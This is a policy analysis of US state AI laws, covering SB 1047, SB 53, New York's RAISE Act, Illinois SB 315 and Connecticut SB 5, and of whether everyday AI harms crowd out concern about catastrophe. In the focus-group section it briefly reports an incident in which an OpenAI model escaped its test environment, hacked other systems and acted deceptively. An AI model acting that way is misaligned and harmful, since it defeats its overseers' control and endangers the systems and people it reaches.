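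Newsom (2024) conceded much of the supporters' case in his September 29 veto message. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that the state might have to act without Congress. His main objection was to the bill's criteria for which models it would cover, and he made two arguments against them.

Newsom's first objection was that small, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security." This is partly right, because training cost is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a cheap model built for biology might be more useful to a weapon maker than an expensive chatbot. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the state with no such rules for any of them. Newsom also gave no evidence that a partial law would make people complacent,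 though Masley has a similar worry about data-center moratoriums.

He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Those criteria suit a consumer AI law. A hiring program can unfairly reject thousands of applicants however little it cost to train, so regulating it by its use makes sense. The criteria suit catastrophic risk less well. Someone could ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon, or steal a model before its developer released it, and in both cases the danger comes from what the model can do.

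The remark about basic functions also exaggerates the burden. An airline that built its refund chatbot on a covered model would have had no new safety duties. The model's developer would have had to follow a protocol for the model whether customers used it for refunds or chemistry.

Bennett of SAG-AFTRA had praised SB 1047 for targeting only very powerful and expensive systems, the same feature that Newsom criticized. So the union with the best-known grievance about everyday AI did not object to regulating models based on their size.

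Newsom presented consumer AI laws as a better kind of regulation. He praised bills on misinformation, deepfakes, privacy and disruption of the workforce, and noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. But he didn't claim that SB 1047 had taken time from the other bills, and the legislature had passed both kinds. His message shows that a politician can use everyday harms to justify vetoing a frontier law, but it doesn't show that he would have signed SB 1047 if nobody had been worried about deepfakes.

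### Industry pressure and the state's economy

Business groups had already made Newsom's argument before the veto. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organizations asked for a veto and criticized the bill for regulating the technology instead of its uses. They said that using a model's size to measure its risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow." In the sponsors' release, Wiener mocked the same combination by summarizing the veto message as a complaint that the bill didn't go far enough, yet went too far.

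The resemblance doesn't prove that Newsom borrowed the argument. Ng and others had been making it since the summer, and an adviser could have read it in the newspapers. The Chamber also quoted Newsom's warning at a symposium in Berkeley earlier in the year that the state could put itself in a "perilous position" if it regulated too much or chased "a shiny object." He was evidently wary of overregulation before the autumn lobbying began, and business groups may have strengthened a view he already held.

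The veto message itself reflects economic interest. In its third paragraph, Newsom pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he later worried about curtailing innovation. The Chamber had warned him about lost tax revenue in what it called an incredibly challenging budget year. Meta held events to rally startups against the bill. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from Newsom's party opposed it, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained even after the August amendments. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry.

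The industry was divided. Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position. Large unions and famous donors urged Newsom to sign the bill. He was willing to impose some duties on AI companies, since he signed AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

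Newsom's later conduct is a better guide to which objection mattered. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and developers by revenue, regardless of how anyone uses the models. This suggests he didn't object in principle to selecting by size. SB 53 relies more on transparency than SB 1047 did, so the burden on developers was probably a larger obstacle than the lack of a test for high-risk uses. But he had consulted experts in the meantime and may have changed his mind.

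None of this shows whether Newsom feared the industry's lobbyists or sincerely believed that strict rules would drive away his state's most successful industry, because he would have acted much the same in either case. Under either explanation, he used everyday AI harms more to justify the veto than he was motivated by them.

### Whether the allies moved any votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1, when most of its listed supporters were still AI safety groups and technology firms. The coalition then grew, but the opposition grew faster. In late August, the bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The new allies may have kept the Senate margin from shrinking further, or they may have made no difference.

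Several of them got involved too late to influence legislators. SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature. It wrote to Newsom on September 9, the day the bill reached his desk according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). ParentsTogether Action, NAVA and the entertainers wrote after that. SEIU backed the bill before SAG-AFTRA did and could have lobbied legislators, but no published study compares the votes of legislators close to unions with those of other legislators.

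Supporters who wrote in September had only the governor left to persuade, and he vetoed the bill. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that threshold.

Polls had given Newsom little reason to fear that signing the bill would be unpopular, but no reason to think that many voters would punish a veto. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to his office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition, in a state of about 39 million people. SAG-AFTRA alone had appealed to its 160,000 members. If each call had come from a different member, about one member in forty would have called.

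## Whether worry about everyday harms crowds out worry about catastrophe

In his veto message, Newsom cited laws on deepfakes and other known risks to argue against a law on catastrophe. A governor can do that regardless of how voters feel. But the rival argument is also that voters who get angrier about chatbots or data centers have less concern left for catastrophic risk. If so, everyday distrust could reduce existing support for frontier laws.

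Crowding out can reduce a person's worry about a danger, which is how concerned they feel when it comes to mind, or their attention to it, which is how often they think, read and talk about it. The woman in Pennsylvania may spend every evening on zoning rules and never read about frontier AI, yet still tell a pollster that an AI catastrophe frightens her as much as ever.

### The finite pool of worry

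In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. The psychologist Elke Weber, who studies responses to climate change, developed this into the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others, even if those other dangers are as great as before. Her evidence included a finding that farmers in Argentina worried less about political risks when they worried more about the climate.

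COVID-19 allowed a larger test because it added a frightening new danger while climate change continued. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) compared surveys with social media activity. People paid less attention to climate change while the pandemic dominated the news, but didn't worry about it less. Those who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about the climate. The results fit a finite pool of attention better than a finite pool of worry.

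If worry about AI works the same way, news about chatbots and data centers should make people think about catastrophe less but not fear it less. The comparison is imperfect because a virus and a warming climate are separate subjects, while everyday and catastrophic AI harms come from the same technology and often the same companies. A story about one may therefore remind people of the other. The two may also compete more directly for attention, if people think of AI as a single problem and take that problem to be data centers.

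### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

Most of the public dispute has been about the opposite effect, whether talk of catastrophe draws concern away from everyday harms. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," according to *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Some critics add that talk of catastrophe suits technology companies because it concerns speculative future systems rather than the products they already sell.

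*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens to individuals, using three experiments run in 2024. The 10,800 participants came from the online panel Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

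Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

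The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
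| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

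Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, but only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. If the drop is real, it may be because problems such as biased hiring programs seem less serious to people who have just read about human extinction.

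The first experiment even suggests that concern about catastrophe spills over to everyday harms. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by about two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential harms. The spillover argument, however, depends on concern spreading from everyday harms to catastrophe.

These ratings measure beliefs about AI, and worry only indirectly. Someone can think deepfakes are as likely as before and still worry about them less. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the conclusion modestly, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

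The critics' claim about individuals therefore has little support, but many critics were more concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of the evidence and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once accepted the distraction argument, said when the study appeared that he had been wrong. He thought talk of catastrophe had distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy.

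### Whether present harms distract from catastrophe

The more important effect for frontier laws is the one Masley fears, in which concern about data centers or chatbots displaces concern about powerful models. Some people who want to halt AI development have a similar fear. Someone who thinks bias is the real problem with AI may try to remove the bias and otherwise let development continue.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could test whether worry about everyday harms crowds out worry about catastrophe, because some participants read only headlines about immediate harms before rating existential risks. Their article graphs each group's average ratings, but its text gives no estimate of how those headlines affected ratings of existential risk. They have published their data and code, so other researchers could calculate the effect.

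Until someone tests this, we shouldn't assume that the effect is the same in both directions. People hear about layoffs and deepfakes all the time, so five headlines about extinction are unlikely to displace those worries. They hear about extinction less often. Participants also rated AI as less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones, and less likely to cause them, which fits the ranking of fears in most national polls. A weaker belief might be easier to displace, but it also has less room to decline.

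In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her team come closer to testing the effect of everyday harms. They had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions described a single victim, and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern about AI risks, and the single-victim versions increased it more.

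The experiment shows that a story about an everyday harm can make people more concerned about AI risks in general. The published summary doesn't report concern about catastrophe separately, so that concern could have fallen even as general concern rose. Participants also rated their concern both before and after the story, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, the only story about something that hadn't happened. This weakens the rival argument's second premise, that everyday harms are more vivid than a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. A writer can make a future disaster vivid by describing one victim, but reporters rarely do this because they have no victim to interview.

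### What focus groups did when they heard about everyday harms first

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a script that moves from everyday harms to catastrophe, much as the "gateway" strategy recommends. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened in separate groups. Each group first heard about jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, and later about catastrophic risks.

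In July, the script supported its warning about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

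Everyday grievances evidently didn't stop these people from becoming alarmed about powerful AI a few minutes later, which counts against a strong form of crowding out. But the July conservatives also heard about everyday harms and still found catastrophe implausible, so the grievances didn't produce the alarm by themselves. Evidence about a frontier model seems to have persuaded the August groups, which makes their alarm closer to direct concern than to spillover from everyday grievances.

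Engagious changed other parts of the script between July and August, including a claim that AI makes people dumber, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Every group also heard about the everyday harms first, so testing whether that opening helped would require comparison groups that started with the Hugging Face story. The memo doesn't give the number of participants or name a client.

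Participants in July supported all six of the script's proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included federal testing of AI systems, incident reporting, an emergency shutdown switch and more say for citizens over data centers. So voters may not need to fear a catastrophe to support frontier laws. The groups don't show whether everyday grievances led to this support, since people who simply like safety rules would have reacted the same way.

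### Months of news coverage

Survey experiments that test a single exposure are weak evidence about the effects of months of news. The effect of five headlines may fade within days, while coverage that continues for a year may change what people regard as the main problem with AI. These experiments also assign the reading, so they can't detect the competition for attention that Sisco and colleagues found. In ordinary life, someone who reads three articles about a data center may skip the one about a frontier model.

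In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tracked Google searches for "AI extinction," "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation," which had been near zero, also rose.

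Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI and stories about a present harm were using it up, those searches should have fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues think the small rise was a by-product of the larger one, which would mean a present harm led some people to read about extinction. However, they warn that search patterns are volatile, and other AI news that month could also explain the rise. Very few people searched for the term at any point.

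LessWrong is an online forum where people have discussed AI catastrophe for many years. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that the forum's discussion moved strongly toward tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and somewhat further after GPT-4. But most forum writers continued to cover the full range of risks rather than splitting into camps. This resembles the COVID-19 result, in which people stayed worried even as their attention shifted. The forum's members are an extreme case, though, because people who joined a website to discuss extinction are unlikely to stop thinking about it.

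National polls also don't show worry about catastrophe falling as everyday grievances grow. Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026, yet Reuters/Ipsos found no real drop in fear for humankind's future. Crowding out could still have happened if incidents such as the Hugging Face attack raised that fear while concern about data centers lowered it by a similar amount. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to interview the same people repeatedly and compare places with and without a data-center dispute.

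### The case that worries about AI reinforce each other

Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously deny that worry about everyday harms competes with worry about catastrophe. They argue that the two are complements, because someone who learns a new reason to fear a technology rarely concludes that its other dangers are smaller. Many safeguards also help with both kinds of harm. A company that has to test a model before releasing it might discover both that the model encourages self-harm and that it can help build a weapon.

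In most of the data on individuals, worry about everyday harms does not appear to crowd out worry about catastrophe. The existential-risk headlines tended to raise ratings of immediate harms, and Ward's everyday stories raised concern about AI in general. Germans who were most worried about misinformation were far more likely to fear uncontrollable AI. None of this proves that an everyday harm makes people fear catastrophe.

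An everyday harm may strengthen fear of catastrophe if it makes AI look dangerous, as when a chatbot manipulates a lonely teenager, but weaken it if it makes AI look merely incompetent. Researchers who group bias, deepfakes and job losses as "immediate risks" can't detect this difference, because the opposite effects would cancel out in the average.

### Jobs and children compared with extinction

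Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which topics make people want to act. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025, recruiting them from five online panels with demographic quotas. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The test used 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average.

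Messages about jobs scored highest overall. Messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied less than those for any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The result is discouraging for a campaign about extinction, but less so for frontier laws. SB 53 lists help with weapons of mass destruction as one of its dangers, and messages about weapons did better than messages about existential risk. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who are not the audience people usually associate with AI regulation. Presenting a frontier bill as protection against biological weapons might therefore mobilize people whom a warning about extinction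 would not.

Three messages per subject is also a small sample. One unpopular message, about AI as a therapist, considerably lowered the average for mental health. Different messages on existential risk might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its framing.

The method can't show crowding out, because a respondent who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling necessarily ranks it above the other three on the screen. The low score for existential risk means that people found it less compelling than jobs, but they could still be more worried about it than they were a year earlier.

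The organizations behind the test had an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risks, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes earlier in 2025, and the test supported the strategy it had chosen.

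### Why people can act on jobs or children without wanting a frontier law

The message test measured which messages would make people more likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but not what they wanted the petition to demand. Someone could therefore count as mobilized without asking for a frontier AI law. For example, a parent who finds a message about children compelling may want age limits on chatbots, and a worker who fears losing a job may want retraining or a tax on automation.

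In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They showed randomly assigned groups an invented political statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points over the control group.

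That extra demand did not show up in support for constraints on large technology companies, which the pessimistic, optimistic and balanced statements all raised slightly and by similar amounts. If fear for jobs had turned people toward regulation, the pessimistic statement should have raised that support more than the others did. It did raise support for taxing robots more than the optimistic statement did, but a robot tax is a remedy for lost jobs and would do nothing about weapons or loss of control.

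Other evidence is more favorable to spillover. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched videos of AI doing a core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A direct threat to people's jobs may therefore lead them to demand action on the technology itself, though "AI regulation" could mean workplace rules.

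People are also much more likely to say they will act than to act. Almost 43% of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed said they intended to sign an online petition on automation and AI, but only around 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. In focus groups for the message test, people who cared deeply about jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less political pressure than one would expect from its score.

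Trippenbach and colleagues believe that pressure over everyday harms can still lead to protection against catastrophe. Outrage over a teenager's suicide, for example, could produce mandatory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help with more dangerous models. They admit that this is "not automatic" and that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans. Their argument depends on what legislators write into the law, so voters who don't care about frontier AI could still contribute to a law that regulates it.

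A better experiment would measure opinions of particular laws. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about jobs lost to AI, AI's harm to children or a subject unrelated to AI, several times a week for a month. Participants would then rate their worry about catastrophe. Next, they would hear arguments for and against two bills, one like SB 53 and one on chatbots or layoffs, and judge each bill separately. Finally, they would choose which bill their legislature should take up first, and could send a real message to a representative about either.

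| Result among readers of everyday stories, compared with the unrelated subject | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More support for the frontier bill | Spillover |
| More support for the consumer bill only | Mobilization without spillover |
| Less worry about catastrophe | Crowding out of worry |
| Equal worry, but fewer messages about the frontier bill | Crowding out of attention or effort |

If about 75% of people support the frontier bill at the start, as in Massachusetts, researchers would need roughly 3,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point change. Three such groups would total slightly fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their experiments. Keeping participants reading for a month would be harder than recruiting them, and those who dropped out might be the people who cared least about AI.

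## Whether consumer AI laws replace frontier laws or accompany them

Worrying about chatbots or data centers doesn't seem to stop people from worrying about AI catastrophe. But their legislators may still pass a chatbot law instead of a frontier law, even if every voter would like both.

Consumer AI laws could replace frontier laws in two ways. Legislatures have limited hearing days, and their members can take on only so many well-funded opponents in a year, so a consumer bill may use up the time and votes that a frontier bill needed. In that case, frontier bills should stall while consumer bills advance. Alternatively, a consumer law may convince the public that the state has dealt with AI, so legislators lose a reason to do more. Demand for a frontier law should then fall after a consumer law passes.

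### An easier option lowered support for a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found something like the second effect in climate policy. They asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a milder measure, either alone or with the tax, that would enroll electricity customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option and 55% did when the milder measure was also available.

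In a later experiment that emphasized the tax's cost to households, support for the tax was 45% when it was the only option and 26% when the green-energy plan was also available. When the other option was automatic enrollment in a pension plan, support was 44%. The milder measure reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem.

A chatbot law should therefore weaken support for a frontier law mainly among voters who think of AI as one problem. The woman in Pennsylvania might see a chatbot law as a response to AI as a whole, or as consumer protection that has little to do with biological weapons. Politicians encourage the first view when they give both kinds of law the same label. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers both chatbots and catastrophic risk. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing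 California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also describes SB 53 as designed to "enhance online safety."

Hagmann and colleagues repeated the test on 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy. Support for the tax was 76% among those asked about it first and 59% among those who had first considered the green-energy plan, so expertise evidently does little to prevent the drop. But telling members of the public how little the green-energy plan would achieve raised support for the tax to 72%, compared with 60% among those who heard about the plan without that warning. Campaigners for a frontier bill could also point out what a new chatbot law doesn't cover.

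The comparison with carbon taxes exaggerates the danger in one respect. A carbon tax costs voters money, which gives them a motive to believe that a painless measure is enough. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the revenue could lower their other taxes. A frontier law costs developers money, so voters have less reason to convince themselves that it is unnecessary. Legislators have more reason to do so, because developers lobby them and sometimes threaten to leave the state.

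### Six legislative sessions

| State and year | Frontier measure | Consumer AI measures in the same session | What happened to the frontier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | SB 1047 | Laws on deepfakes, digital replicas of performers and labels for AI-made content | Vetoed |
| California, 2025 | SB 53 | SB 243, on companion chatbots | Signed |
| New York, 2025 | RAISE Act | Safeguards for companion chatbots | Signed in a weaker form |
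| Illinois, 2026 | SB 315 | Seven other bills on everyday technology, including companion chatbots and customer-service bots | Signed |
| Connecticut, 2026 | One section of SB 5, on whistleblowers | The rest of SB 5, including companion chatbots and automated hiring | Signed |
| Colorado, 2026 | None enacted | A rewritten AI Act, on automated decisions | No frontier law |

New York's legislature and, in 2025, California's passed both consumer AI laws and a frontier law. This contradicts strict substitution, in which a legislature that passes consumer AI laws doesn't pass a frontier law. California's legislature also passed both kinds of bills in 2024, so neither time nor votes kept it from sending Newsom the frontier bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and used the consumer laws to justify the veto.

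Illinois is a better test of the effect of limited time, because its frontier bill arrived late. Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, describes eight bills that senators announced on May 13, about two weeks before the session ended. SB 315 was the frontier bill. The others dealt with companion chatbots, customer-service bots, ticket-buying bots, personal data, rent-setting software, facial recognition in schools and AI grading. SB 317, the customer-service bill, would have made an airline, for example, tell customers that they were talking to a machine.

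Seven bills on everyday grievances did not keep Illinois's frontier bill, SB 315, from passing, even in a rushed session. All eight bills cleared committee on the day of the announcement. Only the bills on personal data and rents split the parties, so the frontier bill was less controversial than those two. A week later the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). The House passed it unanimously. On the session's last day, lawmakers also took up a children's social media bill, which passed both chambers without opposition, according to IPM News' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026).

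None of this shows that the everyday bills helped SB 315. Senator Bill Cunningham, who led the package, cited Congress's inaction and the example of California and New York as reasons for acting. Legislators estimated that Illinois and those two states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice, and industry lobbyists urged them to aim for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audits. A frontier bill that the largest developers accept can pass without much public anger.

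Everyday concerns may still have helped SB 315 get considered. The package followed nearly 11 hours of Senate hearings on dozens of AI bills, and Cunningham said it came partly out of those hearings. Without concern about chatbots, the legislature might not have held them. But the sponsors argued for SB 315 by citing larger dangers. Representative Daniel Didech, its House sponsor, pointed to an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a water utility.

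### States with a chatbot law and no frontier law

A wider count slightly strengthens the case that consumer AI laws replace frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) listed six states with companion-chatbot laws in May 2026: New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa. Connecticut was about to become the seventh. In July, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to place transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa therefore had a chatbot law but no frontier law.

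Those four states are cases of substitution only if their chatbot laws stopped frontier bills that otherwise had a real chance of passing. Most states have no frontier law. Of the 43 states not on DLA Piper's list, only Illinois had one by July, compared with two of the seven on it. Chatbot laws and frontier laws thus tend to occur together, though seven states is a very small sample. The most likely reason is that states whose politicians like to regulate technology pass more laws of both kinds.

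Colorado is the strongest candidate for a state where work on a consumer AI law left no time for a frontier law. In 2024 it passed a consumer law, the broad AI Act, aimed at discrimination by automated systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses objected, and the legislature postponed the act in a special session in August 2025 and rewrote it in 2026. Colorado's politicians spent two years arguing about AI without producing a frontier law. But the argument could have displaced a frontier law only if a frontier bill had serious support, and most states that avoided such a fight have no frontier law either.

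### The frontier laws that passed demanded less

Passing both consumer and frontier AI laws would be weaker evidence that consumer laws don't replace frontier laws if legislatures could pass the frontier laws only by making them mild. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, and SB 315 is between them. The Illinois provisions come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except for the penalties, which Dougherty reports.

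| Duty of a large developer | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
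| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 leaves out the duties in SB 1047 that would have applied whatever a developer's own safety plan said. A company that followed a poor plan could still have broken SB 1047 by failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 mostly requires a company to write a plan, publish it and follow it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation of SB 1047 could have approached $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

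In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The signed law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

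The timing in California doesn't support the idea that consumer AI laws caused this weakening. A governor who had just signed a popular chatbot law might feel free to accept a weaker law on catastrophic risk, but Newsom signed SB 53, the catastrophic risk law, two weeks before SB 243, the chatbot law. Public satisfaction with SB 243 therefore can't have weakened SB 53, although Newsom knew both bills were coming.

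The veto of SB 1047 explains SB 53's lighter duties better than chatbot legislation does. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed the first. He based SB 53 on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had warned that SB 1047 would cripple university research, but she and her co-leaders welcomed SB 53 as a move toward "trust but verify." *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the law as the end of a tumultuous year of negotiations. Those negotiations had to satisfy the governor, the researchers and the industry, who would have wanted lighter duties even without a chatbot law.

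Strict consumer AI bills also failed in California. AB 2930, which would have made companies check automated decision tools for discrimination, died at the end of the 2024 session. In October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering many companion chatbots to children. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted firing and discipline by algorithm. If consumer laws were displacing frontier laws, the strict consumer bills should have done better. In both years, how much a bill demanded of companies seems to have mattered more than whether it addressed everyday harms or catastrophe.

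That rule has exceptions. SB 243 exposes companies to lawsuits from injured users, which SB 53 doesn't do. People also tend to call a bill "demanding" when companies have fought it hard, so the label is partly a judgment made after the fact.

Illinois shows that a mild first law doesn't have to set the standard for later ones. SB 315 includes the 72-hour deadline and yearly audit that SB 53 left out, and it also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the auditor checks whether a company meets the act's requirements, which leave most of the safety plan to the company. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could pass the audit and its model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world."

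In the carbon tax experiment, the milder measure displaced the tax when both addressed the same problem. This suggests that a weak frontier law such as SB 53 is more likely than a chatbot law such as SB 243 to displace a stronger frontier law such as SB 1047. Voters who hear that their state has passed a landmark law against AI catastrophe have more reason to think the matter is settled than voters who hear about a chatbot law. No published poll seems to have tested this by comparing demand for stricter frontier rules before and after a state passed its first frontier law.

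### One section out of thirty-nine in Connecticut

Connecticut's SB 5 is mostly a consumer AI law. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) lists companion chatbots, hiring tools, social media, labels showing the origin of digital content and notices of AI-related layoffs among the subjects of the law's 39 sections. Section 2 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines in nearly the same way as SB 53, but it leaves out the case in which a model evades its developer's control.

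The duties in that section are narrow. A frontier developer may not punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports by January 2027, and must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. The section doesn't require developers to publish a safety plan, assess catastrophic risks or report incidents to the state. The fine is at most $1,000 per violation, whatever the developer's size, though the attorney general can also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

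The same act regulates chatbots in more detail than catastrophic risk, for which it provides only a channel for complaints. A chatbot operator must detect signs that a user may be suicidal, refer the user to help, publish its protocol, and remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine.

Substitution predicts this pattern, particularly if people come to believe that Connecticut now regulates frontier AI. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) lists "frontier model governance" among the act's subjects, while Levi and colleagues don't count Connecticut among the states with a frontier law. A legislator who proposes a full frontier law there next year may hear that the state already has one.

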